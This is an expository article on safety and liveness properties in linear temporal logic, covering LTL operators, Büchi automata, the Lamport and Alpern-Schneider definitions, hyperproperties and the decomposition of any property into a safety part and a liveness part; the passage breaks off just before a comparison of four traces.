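# Safety and liveness properties in propositional temporal logic

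## Traces, temporal logic and automata

Safety and liveness are two classes of requirement on systems that run without a planned end, such as operating systems, network protocols and machine controllers. Roughly, a safety property excludes some bad event and a liveness property requires some good one. Engineers often write such requirements in propositional temporal logic, a formal language now usually called linear temporal logic (LTL). Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977. In 1988 Wolfgang Thomas characterised the safety and liveness properties that LTL can express, and studied whether an algorithm can recognise them. This matters in practice because the class of a requirement affects what a monitor can detect while a system, such as a learning agent, is running. Thomas's results rest on older work about infinite sequences, first-order logic and finite automata.

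### One system and its runs

Take an arbiter, a component that controls access to a shared resource such as a printer. At each step a client may request the printer, and the arbiter may grant it. Two atomic propositions, statements that are simply true or false at a given moment, describe all of this: r for "there is a request" and g for "there is a grant". The set of propositions true at a moment is then a full description of that moment, and there are four such sets: ∅, {r}, {g} and {r, g}. They form a finite alphabet. A run of the arbiter is a sequence of these letters, and Geatti and Montanari (2023), in *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*, draw one that begins

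{r}, {r}, {r, g}, {r}, {r, g}, {r}, …

An arbiter is meant to serve clients for as long as it has power, and the step at which the power will fail is not known when the specification is written. Any fixed cut-off would be arbitrary, since a client that makes a request at step 5 and has no grant by step 10 may still get one at step 11. A run is therefore usually modelled as an infinite sequence of letters, called a trace or an infinite word. A program that halts fits this model if its last letter repeats for ever.

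A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement. For example, "every request eventually gets a grant" is the set of traces in which each position with r has a position with g at or after it. The arbiter corresponds to the set of traces it can produce, and it is correct when that set is a subset of the property. Some reasonable requirements cannot be expressed as sets of traces. "A reset always remains possible" concerns the tree of possible futures at each moment, which no single trace contains. Wolper's *The Tableau Method for Temporal Logic* describes the branching-time logics used for such requirements.

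### The formulas of LTL

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions using the connectives ¬, ∧, ∨ and → and temporal operators. A formula is true or false at a position of a trace, with positions numbered from 0. A proposition p holds at position i when the letter at i contains p, and the connectives have their usual meaning.

| Formula | Name | Holds at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next | φ holds at i + 1 |
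| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some j ≥ i, and φ holds at every k with i ≤ k < j |
| φ R ψ | release | ψ holds at every j ≥ i; or φ holds at some k ≥ i and ψ holds at every position from i to k inclusive |
| Fφ | eventually | φ holds at some j ≥ i |
| Gφ | always | φ holds at every j ≥ i |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds at i, or Gφ does |
| Yφ | yesterday | i > 0 and φ holds at i − 1 |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ holds at some j ≤ i, and φ holds at every k with j < k ≤ i |
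| Oφ | once | φ holds at some j ≤ i |
| Hφ | historically | φ holds at every j ≤ i |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0, and the formula defines the property consisting of all traces that satisfy it.

Some of the ten operators can be defined from others. With ⊤ for "true", Fφ is ⊤ U φ, Gφ is ¬F¬φ, and φ R ψ is ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ); once and historically are defined from since in the same way. Release is the least intuitive of the ten, but Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, keep it as a basic operator so that they can push every negation inwards until it applies only to atomic propositions. Until and weak until differ only on traces where φ holds for ever and ψ never holds, which make φ U ψ false and φ W ψ true.

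The operators in the table include the present in both the future and the past. Other papers, such as *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties* (Wilke, 1999), use a strict until that begins at i + 1. The strict version needs no separate X, because next can be written as ⊥ U φ, where ⊥ is "false".

Two formulas show the definitions at work:

- G(r → Fg): each request has a grant at the same moment or later.
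- G(g → Or): each grant has a request at the same moment or earlier.

Suppose the arbiter's trace continues with ∅ forever after the six letters above. Grants occur at positions 2 and 4, so Fg holds at positions 0 to 4 and at no later position. Position 5 has a request but Fg is false there, so G(r → Fg) is false at position 0. The second formula, G(g → Or), is true because a request occurs at or before each grant. If the letter at position 6 is {g} instead, both formulas are true. The first six letters therefore do not determine whether the first formula is true, which is typical of liveness.

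The second formula holds even on the trace {r}, {g}, {g}, {g}, …, where a single request precedes endless grants. A stronger formula uses the operator S (since) to rule out this trace. The abbreviation *pending* stands for ¬g S (r ∧ ¬g), which holds when some request was not granted immediately and no grant has come after it. Then G(g → (r ∨ Y *pending*)) allows a grant only if there is a request now or one was pending a step ago, so the trace fails at position 2.

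A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it, and valid if every trace does. Gp ∧ F¬p, one of Wolper's examples, is unsatisfiable, so its negation is valid. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. EXPSPACE is the larger class in which the memory may grow as 2 to the power of a polynomial in that length. Satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is in PSPACE and is as hard as any problem there.

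### Büchi automata

The tableau method, an algorithm for checking satisfiability, also provides a way to translate formulas into automata. It splits a formula into a part about now and a part about the next step. Fg becomes "g now, or Fg at the next step", and φ U ψ becomes "ψ now, or else φ now and φ U ψ at the next step". Repeated splitting produces a graph whose nodes are sets of formulas still to be fulfilled. Wolper counts at most 2^(4ℓ) nodes for a formula of length ℓ. A path through the graph describes a trace, but g can be postponed at every step of a path, so that Fg is never fulfilled. This failure cannot be detected from any finite part of the path, so an automaton that recognises such properties needs an acceptance condition on the whole infinite run.

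In the early 1960s, J. Richard Büchi introduced a type of automaton that reads infinite traces. A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet, one or more initial states, a set of transitions and a set of accepting states. Each transition goes from one state to another, or back to the same state, on a letter of the alphabet. A run on a trace starts in an initial state and follows one transition per letter. The automaton accepts a trace if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often.

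For G(r → Fg) two states are enough. The automaton starts in *idle*, which is also its only accepting state.

| From | on ∅ | on {r} | on {g} | on {r, g} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *idle* (initial, accepting) | *idle* | *waiting* | *idle* | *idle* |
| *waiting* | *waiting* | *waiting* | *idle* | *idle* |

The run is in *waiting* exactly when *pending* held at the last letter read. On the trace that ends in ∅ forever, the run goes *idle*, *waiting*, *waiting*, *idle*, *waiting*, *idle*, *waiting*, and stays in *waiting* from then on. The automaton rejects this trace because the run visits *idle* only three times rather than infinitely often.

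This automaton is deterministic because each state has exactly one transition for each letter, so each trace has exactly one run. A nondeterministic automaton may have several runs on the same trace. On finite words, where a run accepts if it ends in an accepting state, both kinds of automaton recognize the same languages, but a deterministic one can need more states. The subset construction turns a nondeterministic automaton with n states into an equivalent deterministic one with at most 2ⁿ states. After each prefix, the state of the new automaton is the set of all states the original could be in.

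This does not hold for infinite words. Geatti and Montanari give the standard example, the traces over {a, b} that contain only finitely many a's. If a means "a request arrives" and b means "no request arrives", the property is that requests eventually stop. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for this property has a state q₀ that loops on both letters, and a transition on b to an accepting state q₁ that loops on b alone. If the a's stop, some run moves to q₁ after the last a and stays there.

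Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces with finitely many a's. It accepts b, b, b, …, so its run is in an accepting state after some number of b's. We can follow these b's with one a and then only b's. The new trace still has finitely many a's, so the automaton accepts it too. Because the automaton is deterministic, its run on the new trace starts with the same states as before, and it must reach an accepting state again after the a and finitely many further b's. We can insert another a there and repeat this forever. The resulting trace contains infinitely many a's, but its run visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts a trace it should reject.

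The subset construction fails here. On a, b, a, b, … the set is {q₀} after each a and {q₀, q₁} after each b. The accepting state q₁ appears in infinitely many of the sets, but each time on a different run, and each of those runs ends at the next a. Thomas (1996), in *Languages, Automata, and Logic*, explains the general problem and presents a solution, a theorem that Robert McNaughton proved in 1966. Every Büchi automaton has a deterministic equivalent if the acceptance condition may be richer. One such condition lists sets of states and accepts a run when the states it visits infinitely often form exactly one of the listed sets. For "finitely many a's", two states are enough, one recording that the last letter was a and the other that it was b, with a list that contains only the set with the second state. The general construction is much harder. Shmuel Safra's version turns n states into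 2^O(n log n), compared with 2ⁿ for finite words, and Thomas shows that no construction producing the same kind of automaton can reduce this to 2^O(n). Algorithms that need determinism face this larger increase in states, but avoid it where a property allows them to work with finite words.

### What LTL can and cannot express

Büchi automata recognise more properties than LTL can define. A standard example is the property that p holds at every even position, with no condition on the odd ones. An automaton with two alternating states recognises this property, but Wolper reports that no LTL formula defines it. For example, p ∧ G(p → XXp) is too strict, because if p holds at position 1, the formula requires it to hold at 3, 5 and so on. More generally, LTL cannot count modulo n for any n ≥ 2.

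Three other formalisms define the same properties as LTL. One is first-order logic over the order of positions, whose formulas quantify over positions, compare them with <, and test which propositions hold at them. For example, G(r → Fg) becomes "for every x with r there is a y ≥ x with g". Every LTL formula translates this directly. The converse is Kamp's theorem. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that until and since together can express every first-order formula with one free variable, over the natural numbers and over the real line. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed in 1980 that the future operators alone suffice over infinite traces. Rabinovich (2014), in *A Proof of Kamp's Theorem*, gives a short constructive proof of the translation from first-order logic and notes that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the size of the resulting temporal formula.

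A language, meaning a set of words, is star-free if one can build it from single letters with union, concatenation and complement, without the star that stands for "repeat any number of times". Star-free languages can still contain repetition. Over the alphabet {a, b}, the language consisting of ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free because its words are those that begin with a, end with b, and contain neither aa nor bb, and complement can express each of these conditions. The language of all even-length words of a's is not star-free. Diekert and Gastin (2007) explain why: for every star-free language there is a number n such that, once part of a word is repeated more than n times in a row, adding or removing one repetition doesn't change whether the word is in the language.

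The last description uses automata. Wilke defines a counter as a cycle of at least two distinct states in which the same word takes the automaton from each state to the next and from the last back to the first. The automaton for even length has a counter, since the letter a swaps its two states. An automaton with no counters is called counter-free. A regular language of finite words, one that some finite automaton recognises, is definable in LTL exactly when its smallest deterministic automaton is counter-free. The result carries over to infinite traces, but the definition needs more care because some Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent. Diekert and Gastin prove, for finite and infinite words together, that LTL, first-order logic, star-free expressions and counter-free Büchi automata define the same languages. They also show that polynomial space suffices to decide whether a given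 Büchi automaton recognises one of these languages.

Past operators do not change this boundary. Over infinite traces, every formula with past operators has an equivalent without them, again by the 1980 result of Gabbay and his co-authors. For example, G(g → Or) is equivalent to ¬g W r, which allows no grant before the first request, and no grant at all if no request comes.

Past formulas become most useful on finite words. LTL on finite words keeps the semantics of the table, except that positions stop at the last letter, where Xφ is always false. Such a formula is evaluated at the first position, while a formula that uses only past operators is more naturally evaluated at the last, where it can refer to the whole word. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck proved in 1985 that the two approaches define the same languages of finite words, and these are again the star-free ones. For example, G(r →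 Fg) holds on a finite word when every request has been granted by the end, and the past formula ¬*pending*, evaluated at the last letter, expresses the same property.

The backward reading also makes proofs easier. In *On the expressive power of temporal logic*, Cohen, Perrin and Pin switch to past formulas to show that everything LTL defines on finite words is star-free. A word satisfies Yφ at its last letter exactly when it consists of a word satisfying φ followed by one more letter, and it satisfies Oφ exactly when some nonempty prefix, possibly the whole word, satisfies φ. Both operations preserve star-freeness, and the *since* operator needs only a somewhat longer argument. On an infinite trace, a past formula α holds at position i exactly when the prefix ending at i satisfies α. Gα therefore requires every nonempty prefix to satisfy α, and Thomas's theorem reduces the safety properties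 of LTL to this form.

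## What safety and liveness properties are

### Lamport's distinction

In 1967, Robert Floyd showed how to prove that a sequential program never stops with a wrong result (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Most programs made of several processes are not supposed to stop, so Leslie Lamport generalised both ideas in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). He called a statement that something will not happen a safety property, and a statement that something must happen a liveness property. In his opening example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that can hold b messages, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b.

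To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of clients ahead in a queue. Lamport took the names from Petri nets, an older model of concurrent systems, but the meanings match only loosely. He recalled in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that "safety" in Petri nets is one particular safety property and that "liveness" there is not a correctness property at all.

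By 1985 the usual description was that a safety property rules out some "bad thing" and a liveness property requires some "good thing". Lamport's 1977 definitions do not use the words "bad" or "good". Under either wording, it is unclear whether "a grant within ten steps" is a safety or a liveness property, because it requires something good but also forbids a long wait.

### Two definitions of safety

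Lamport gave a formal definition of safety in 1984 and restated it in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (2019). The definition extends each nonempty prefix of a trace by repeating the prefix's last letter forever, which represents a system that halts at that point. A property P is a safety property in Lamport's sense if a trace belongs to P exactly when all of its extended prefixes belong to P.

This works well for properties that are invariant under stuttering, meaning that repeating letters a finite number of times, or deleting such repetitions, never changes whether a trace has the property. Lamport cared about these properties because one long-lasting state in a coarse description of a system may be many small steps in a finer one, and whether the system meets a requirement should not depend on which description is used.

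Because LTL has the operator X, it can express properties that are not invariant under stuttering, such as G(r → Xg), "a grant comes one step after every request". The trace {r}, {g}, ∅, ∅, … satisfies this property, but repeating the last state of its prefix {r} forever gives {r}, {r}, {r}, …, which doesn't. Lamport's definition therefore doesn't count the property as safety, even though every violation happens at a definite step. In *Safety without Stuttering*, Alpern, Demers and Schneider (1985) gave the example of a clock that must advance at every step, a requirement that no halted trace meets. They agreed with Lamport that only stuttering-invariant properties matter for verifying programs, but called this "a religious issue" and wanted a definition that would serve "many faiths".

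They solved this by allowing any continuation of a prefix, not just the one that repeats its last letter. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives this definition of safety along with the first formal definition of liveness. Let Σ be the alphabet, Σ∗ the set of finite words over it (including the empty word) and Σ^ω the set of traces. For a trace σ, let σᵢ be its first i letters.

- P is a **safety property** if ∀σ ∈ Σ^ω: σ ∉ P → ∃i ≥ 0 ∀β ∈ Σ^ω: σᵢβ ∉ P.
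- P is a **liveness property** if ∀α ∈ Σ∗ ∃β ∈ Σ^ω: αβ ∈ P.

Every trace that violates a safety property P has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend to a trace in P. Such a prefix is called a bad prefix. Equivalently, if every finite prefix of a trace can be extended to a trace in P, the trace itself is in P. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so every finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies the property.

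Under these definitions, a bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, although recognising it may take the whole history up to then. For instance, a grant violates G(g → (r ∨ Y *pending*)) only if no request is waiting. A good thing need not happen at any single point. Starvation freedom, one of Alpern and Schneider's examples, requires a process to make progress infinitely often, which no single event can achieve.

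Alpern and colleagues prove that the two definitions of safety agree on stuttering-invariant properties. Suppose P is a safety property in Lamport's sense, and every prefix of σ has a continuation in P. By Lamport's definition, halting any of these continuations at any point gives a trace in P. So σ halted after any of its prefixes is in P, and by Lamport's definition again, σ is in P, as the 1985 definition requires. This direction of the proof doesn't use stuttering invariance.

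For the converse, suppose P meets the 1985 definition and is invariant under stuttering. If halting σ after any prefix always gives a trace in P, then every prefix of σ has a continuation in P, so σ is in P. Now suppose σ is in P, and let a be its letter at position i. Repeating a there any finite number of times gives another trace in P. So every prefix of the trace that halts at position i has a continuation in P, and the halted trace is therefore in P.

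### How much should liveness include?

Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness could be more permissive than theirs. A more permissive definition would include a property P for which some finite word α has no continuation in P. But then α is a bad thing that P forbids, so P is at least partly a safety property.

A stricter definition is possible, and they consider two. The first, uniform liveness, asks for a single continuation that works after every finite word:

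∃β ∈ Σ^ω ∀α ∈ Σ∗: αβ ∈ P.

The other, absolute liveness, is due to A. P. Sistla. It requires P to be nonempty and every trace in P to work as a continuation of every finite word:

P ≠ ∅, and ∀β ∈ P ∀α ∈ Σ∗: αβ ∈ P.

Absolute liveness implies uniform liveness, which implies liveness. Fg has all three, because putting more letters in front of a trace cannot remove a grant from it. G(r → Fg) does not have absolute liveness. The trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … satisfies the formula because it contains no requests, but {r}, ∅, ∅, ∅, … violates the formula. G(r → Fg) has uniform liveness, because adding any finite prefix to {g}, {g}, {g}, … gives a trace that satisfies the formula.

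Alpern and Schneider separate uniform liveness from liveness with a property whose "good thing" depends on how the run began. An arbiter version is (r → FGg) ∧ (¬r → FG¬g), which requires grants to eventually become permanent if there is a request at the start, and to eventually cease otherwise. Every finite word has an infinite continuation that satisfies the formula, but no single continuation works both for words that begin with a request and for words that don't, so the property is a liveness property but not a uniform liveness property.

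The case against absolute liveness seems to me stronger than the case against uniform liveness. "Every request eventually gets a grant" is a very typical liveness requirement, so a definition that excludes it is not much use. The example against uniform liveness is contrived, and a defender of that definition could accept that it isn't a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider did not claim to prove their own definition correct, because they thought "good thing" too vague for a proof. Instead, they asked anyone who preferred a stricter definition to produce a property that meets theirs but doesn't look like liveness. They also took some reassurance from topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets.

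Gordon Plotkin, who had suggested the topological view, was still unhappy with the definition because the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. For example, FGg and FG¬g are each achievable after any prefix, but no trace satisfies both. So when a specification lists several liveness requirements, checking each one separately doesn't show whether a system can meet them all. But this isn't much of an argument for the stricter definitions, because FGg and FG¬g are both absolute-liveness properties. Intersections and finite unions of safety properties are always safety properties. Infinite unions may not be, since Fg is not a safety property but is the union, over all k, of the safety properties "there is a grant at position k".

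### Sorting some requirements

"A grant within ten steps of every request" is the formula

G(r → (g ∨ Xg ∨ XXg ∨ … ∨ X¹⁰g)),

where X¹⁰ stands for ten X's in a row. If a request at position i gets no grant by position i + 10, the prefix ending there is bad. The requirement is therefore a safety property, despite promising something good. Without the deadline it becomes G(r → Fg), a liveness property. The difference is larger than leaving the deadline unspecified would suggest. A trace in which the first request waits one step, the second two steps, the third three and so on satisfies G(r → Fg), but it violates the bounded version for every possible bound.

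Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) links the safety-like character of bounded response to the progress of time. When each letter counts as one time step, the deadline is sure to pass. With real-valued timestamps, infinitely many events might fit into the first nine seconds, and then a ten-second deadline would never arrive. No finite prefix of such a run would show a violation, because a grant could still come in time. Henzinger therefore defines safety and liveness relative to the assumption that time keeps advancing.

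A co-safety property is the complement of a safety property, so every trace that satisfies it has a finite prefix whose continuations all satisfy it. A co-liveness property is the complement of a liveness property, so every finite word has a continuation that violates it. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) also lists the names "guarantee" for co-safety and "morbidity" for co-liveness.

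| Formula | Safety | Liveness | Co-safety | Co-liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G¬g | yes | no | no | yes |
| Grant within ten steps of every request | yes | no | no | yes |
| Grant within ten steps of the start | yes | no | yes | no |
| Fg | no | yes | yes | no |
| G(r → Fg) | no | yes | no | yes |
| GFp | no | yes | no | yes |
| FGp | no | yes | no | yes |
| p U q | no | no | yes | no |
| ⊤ | yes | yes | yes | no |

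Whether a grant occurs within ten steps of the start depends only on the first eleven letters, so those letters are always enough to decide the property. By contrast, no finite prefix is enough to decide GFp ("p infinitely often") or FGp ("p always, from some point on"), because any finite word can be continued with {p}, {p}, {p}, … to satisfy both formulas or with ∅, ∅, ∅, … to violate both.

The formula p U q is neither a safety nor a liveness property. If neither p nor q holds at position 0, that one letter is a bad prefix, which rules out liveness. If p holds forever and q never does, the trace violates the formula, but every prefix of it can be extended with q to satisfy the formula, which rules out safety. Specifications often mix the two kinds of property. Alpern and Schneider give the example of total correctness, which combines partial correctness with termination. *A Lattice-Theoretic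 Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) discusses a smaller example from Martin Rem, a ∧ F¬a, where the first letter must be a and a different letter must appear later.

The set Σ^ω of all traces is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose P is both, and some trace σ is not in P. Since P is a safety property, σ has a prefix σᵢ with no continuation in P. Since P is a liveness property, every finite word has a continuation in P, including σᵢ. This is a contradiction, so P contains every trace. Conversely, Σ^ω is a safety property because no trace violates it, and a liveness property because it contains every continuation of every finite word. An LTL formula therefore expresses both safety and liveness exactly when it is valid.

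### The everyday meaning of "safe"

Nothing in these definitions measures harm. G¬g, "the arbiter never grants anything", is a safety property, and it describes a useless arbiter.

A system can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, an agent that never acts obeys every prohibition on its own actions. More generally, under Lamport's version of the definition, if a trace satisfies a stuttering-invariant safety property, so does a system that halts after any prefix of that trace. A monitor can therefore enforce many safety properties by stopping the system. Deadlines are an exception, since an arbiter that halts with a request outstanding will miss the ten-step limit.

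Conversely, a system can do serious harm while violating only a liveness property. For example, an infusion pump may be required never to exceed a maximum dose (a safety property) and to deliver every prescribed dose eventually (a liveness property). A pump that stays switched off violates only the
second requirement, but the patient may die. At every moment, the pump could still meet that requirement later, because "eventually" sets no time limit. For the harm to count as a violation at a definite time, the requirement needs a deadline, which makes it a safety property.

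### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements are not sets of traces, so the classification doesn't apply to them directly. An example is expected reward, the usual objective in reinforcement learning. It is an average over all the runs an agent might produce, weighted by their probabilities, so whether one poor run is acceptable depends on the others.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) make the same point about response times in *Hyperproperties*. "In each run, the mean response time is below one second" is a property of traces, but "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" is not, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast. They define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is a member. Their framework also covers probabilistic systems by encoding them as sets of traces with sufficiently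 detailed states.

Their main examples concern secrecy. Noninterference requires that removing the commands of users with high clearance does not change what users with low clearance observe. To check a run, we need to know whether the system has another run with the same public events but without the secret commands.

Two examples show that such requirements are not trace properties. A system with trace set T satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, so removing runs from a correct system or combining the runs of two correct systems cannot cause a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, but removing the first two choices makes it always reveal the secret. Observational determinism, which requires a system to look deterministic to a low-clearance user, still holds when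 runs are removed but can fail when runs are combined. A system that always outputs 0 satisfies it, and so does one that always outputs 1, but a system that may output either does not.

Safety and liveness extend to hyperproperties, with finite sets of finite words in place of single prefixes. A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every system that violates it has a finite set of prefixes such that any system with those prefixes also violates it. It is hyperliveness if every finite set of finite words can be extended to a system that satisfies it. Observational determinism is hypersafety because two runs that visibly diverge are enough to prove a violation. If k prefixes are always enough, the hyperproperty is k-safety.

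In *Automated Software Verification of Hyperliveness* (2024), Beutner writes that most work on verification has concentrated on k-safety. His own method, which he implemented in a tool called ForEx, handles requirements of the form "for all k runs there exist l runs such that together they satisfy a property". Generalised noninterference has this form. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. Finite observations can't refute this requirement, because a missing third run might always appear later. *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* (2025) presents more recent work on proving requirements of this kind.

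### Trees and numerical values

In branching time, a property is a set of infinite trees instead of a set of traces, and it is less obvious what should count as a finite observation. Manolios and Trefler consider two options. Cutting every branch at some finite depth leads to "universally" safe and live properties, while cutting at least one branch and allowing others to remain infinite leads to "existentially" safe and live ones. Roughly, a universally safe property guarantees that nothing bad happens on any branch, and an existentially safe property guarantees this for at least one branch.

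The choice changes the classification. For example, the requirement that a eventually stops occurring on every branch is universally live, because after cutting every branch short we can continue each one without a. It is not existentially live, because a partial tree may already contain an infinite branch on which a always holds, and extending the tree elsewhere does not change that branch.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) replaces true and false with values such as response times or energy use. It defines safety and liveness using a "ghost monitor" that reads a trace letter by letter and tracks which values are still possible. A quantitative property is safe if the monitor can reject every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" after finitely many letters. It is live if every trace whose value is below the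 maximum has some false claim of this form that the monitor can never reject. Minimum response time is safe, because one quick response disproves any claim that responses always take longer. Average response time over an infinite run is both live and co-live, because later responses can raise or lower the average as far as we like. The uniqueness result above also carries over to quantitative properties. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) reports that the only property that is both safe and live is the one that always takes the maximum value.

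Whether a reward measure is safe or co-safe depends on how it combines rewards. Boker and colleagues show that a discounted sum, in which each later reward counts for less by a constant factor γ < 1, is both. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after the first n steps contribute at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so a finite part of the run eventually refutes any false claim that the sum is at least v, or at most v. A long-run average lacks this guarantee because, if high and low rewards remain available, no finite number of steps limits its final value.

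## Splitting a property into a safety part and a liveness part

The formula p U q is neither a safety nor a liveness property, but it seems to combine one of each. The safety part requires p to hold for as long as q has not yet held, and the liveness part requires q to hold eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every set of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, even if no formula or automaton describes the set. The proof is short if we treat traces as points in a topological space.

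### Traces as points in a space

Two traces are close if they share a long prefix. Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, puts two traces at distance 1/n if they first differ at their nth letter. Traces with different first letters are at distance 1, and traces that agree on exactly their first 99 letters are at distance 1/100, however much they differ afterwards.

A distance between traces lets us define limits. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) say that a sequence of traces τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, … converges to σ if, for every m, all the τₖ from some point on have the same first m letters as σ. For example, let τₖ be the trace with a single grant, at position k, and ∅ everywhere else. These traces converge to ∅, ∅, ∅, …, because the first k letters of τₖ are all ∅. Every τₖ satisfies Fg, but their limit does not.

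A set of traces is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, so Fg is not closed. Alpern and Schneider describe the same topology using prefixes. For a finite word α, let αΣ^ω be the set of all traces that begin with α. A set is open if it is a union of such sets, closed if its complement is open, and dense if it intersects every nonempty open set.

The safety properties are exactly the closed sets. If P is a safety property, every trace outside P has a bad prefix α, and then all of αΣ^ω lies outside P. The complement of P is the union of these sets, so it is open and P is closed. Conversely, if P is closed, any trace outside P lies in some αΣ^ω disjoint from P, and this α is a bad prefix.

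The liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. Every nonempty open set contains some αΣ^ω, so P is dense when it shares a trace with each αΣ^ω. Such a trace is a continuation of α that belongs to P, and P is a liveness property when every α has such a continuation.

Plotkin suggested this view, following Michael Smyth's topological work on the semantics of programs. The conflict between FGg and FG¬g is less surprising in topological terms, because dense sets need not overlap. The rational and irrational numbers are each dense in the number line but have no point in common. Co-safety properties are the open sets, since they are the complements of closed sets. A set can also be both closed and open, such as "a grant within ten steps of the start".

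### The closure of a property

The closure of a set is the smallest closed set that contains it. For traces, Manolios and Trefler define it through prefixes:

cl(P) = {σ ∈ Σ^ω : ∀i ≥ 0 ∃β ∈ Σ^ω: σᵢβ ∈ P}.

A trace is in cl(P) if each of its prefixes extends to some member of P. Different prefixes may need different continuations, so the trace itself need not be in P. Every member of P is in cl(P), since it extends each of its own prefixes.

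The set cl(P) is a safety property. If a trace σ is outside cl(P), some prefix σᵢ has no continuation in P, so every trace that begins with σᵢ is also outside cl(P), and σᵢ is a bad prefix for cl(P). Moreover, cl(P) is the smallest safety property containing P. Suppose Q is a safety property with P ⊆ Q, and σ is in cl(P). Each prefix of σ has a continuation in P and therefore in Q, so σ has no bad prefix for Q and must belong to Q.

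It follows that P is a safety property exactly when cl(P) = P, and a liveness property exactly when cl(P) = Σ^ω. The closure of Fg is Σ^ω. The closure of Martin Rem's example a ∧ F¬a is a, because any finite prefix that starts with a can be followed by a different letter. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) gives an example where the closure adds a single run, ignoring repeated states. A counter x starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step and eventually halts. The closure also contains the run in which x goes up forever, because every finite prefix of that run can be extended to a run that halts.

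P and cl(P) have the same prefixes, so no finite observation can tell them apart. Gumm's *Another Glance at the Alpern-Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness* describes how Rem used this to classify properties, grouping those that have the same prefixes. Each group contains exactly one safety property, which is its largest member. The liveness properties form the group that contains Σ^ω.

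### The decomposition theorem

Alpern and Schneider's theorem is that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One choice that always works is

P = cl(P) ∩ (P ∪ (Σ^ω ∖ cl(P))).

The equation follows from set algebra alone. Every member of P is in both cl(P) and P ∪ (Σ^ω ∖ cl(P)). Conversely, a trace in both sets must be in P, because a trace in cl(P) cannot be in Σ^ω ∖ cl(P).

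We already know that cl(P) is a safety property. We still have to show that the second set, L, is dense. Take any finite word α.

- If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L, because L contains P.
- If α has no continuation in P, then no trace that begins with α is in cl(P). All of them are in Σ^ω ∖ cl(P), and so in L.

Either way, α has a continuation in L. In the second case every continuation is in L, because L contains every run that violates the safety part.

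Alpern and Schneider's own proof is by contradiction. If L were not dense, some nonempty open set O would lie inside cl(P) but outside P. Removing O from cl(P) would leave a smaller closed set that still contains P, which is impossible because cl(P) is the smallest such set.

The theorem does not guarantee that the notation used for P can express the two parts. Alpern and Schneider note that a notation with complement and intersection can express both if it can express the closure of P, and Thomas's characterisation of safety implies that LTL can express the closure. Manolios and Trefler describe a simple way to compute the closure directly on a Büchi automaton.

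Very little of the proof is specific to traces. Gumm extends it to complete Boolean algebras, replacing the map from a set of traces to its set of prefixes with any map that preserves joins (the counterpart of unions). One of his applications shows that the split depends on what can be observed. It uses pairs of successive states as observations instead of whole prefixes. A safety property is then one defined by a list of forbidden pairs, and "progress" properties, which allow every pair, take the place of liveness properties. Under this definition, "a grant within ten steps of every request" is a progress property, since every pair of successive states occurs in some trace that meets the deadline.

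*Probably Safe or Live* (2014) proves the theorem for probabilistic systems with the same formula. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* replaces the intersection with a minimum, so a trace's value is the smaller of the values that a safe property and a live property assign to it. In its example, the safe part checks that no response takes longer than the permitted time, and the live part records the average response time for as long as that limit holds.

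### Until, worked in full

The closure of p U q is p W q. Suppose first that a trace satisfies p W q. Either it satisfies p U q, and so is in the closure, or p holds forever. If p holds forever, we can extend any prefix of the trace with {q} to get a trace that satisfies p U q, so the original trace is in the closure too.

Now suppose a trace violates p W q. Then p fails at some first position j, and q does not hold at j or earlier, because otherwise the trace would satisfy p U q. No extension of the prefix ending at j satisfies p U q, since any later q would come after p has failed, so the trace is outside the closure.

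The theorem's liveness part is (p U q) ∨ ¬(p W q). A trace violates this formula exactly when it satisfies p W q but not p U q, which means that p always holds and q never does. The liveness part is therefore equivalent to the simpler formula F(¬p ∨ q), "eventually p fails or q holds".

Most people would write Fq as the liveness part instead. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, asks students to work out the decomposition as a puzzle, hints that they should start from the liveness part, and gives the answer (p W q) ∧ Fq. Four traces show how the versions compare.

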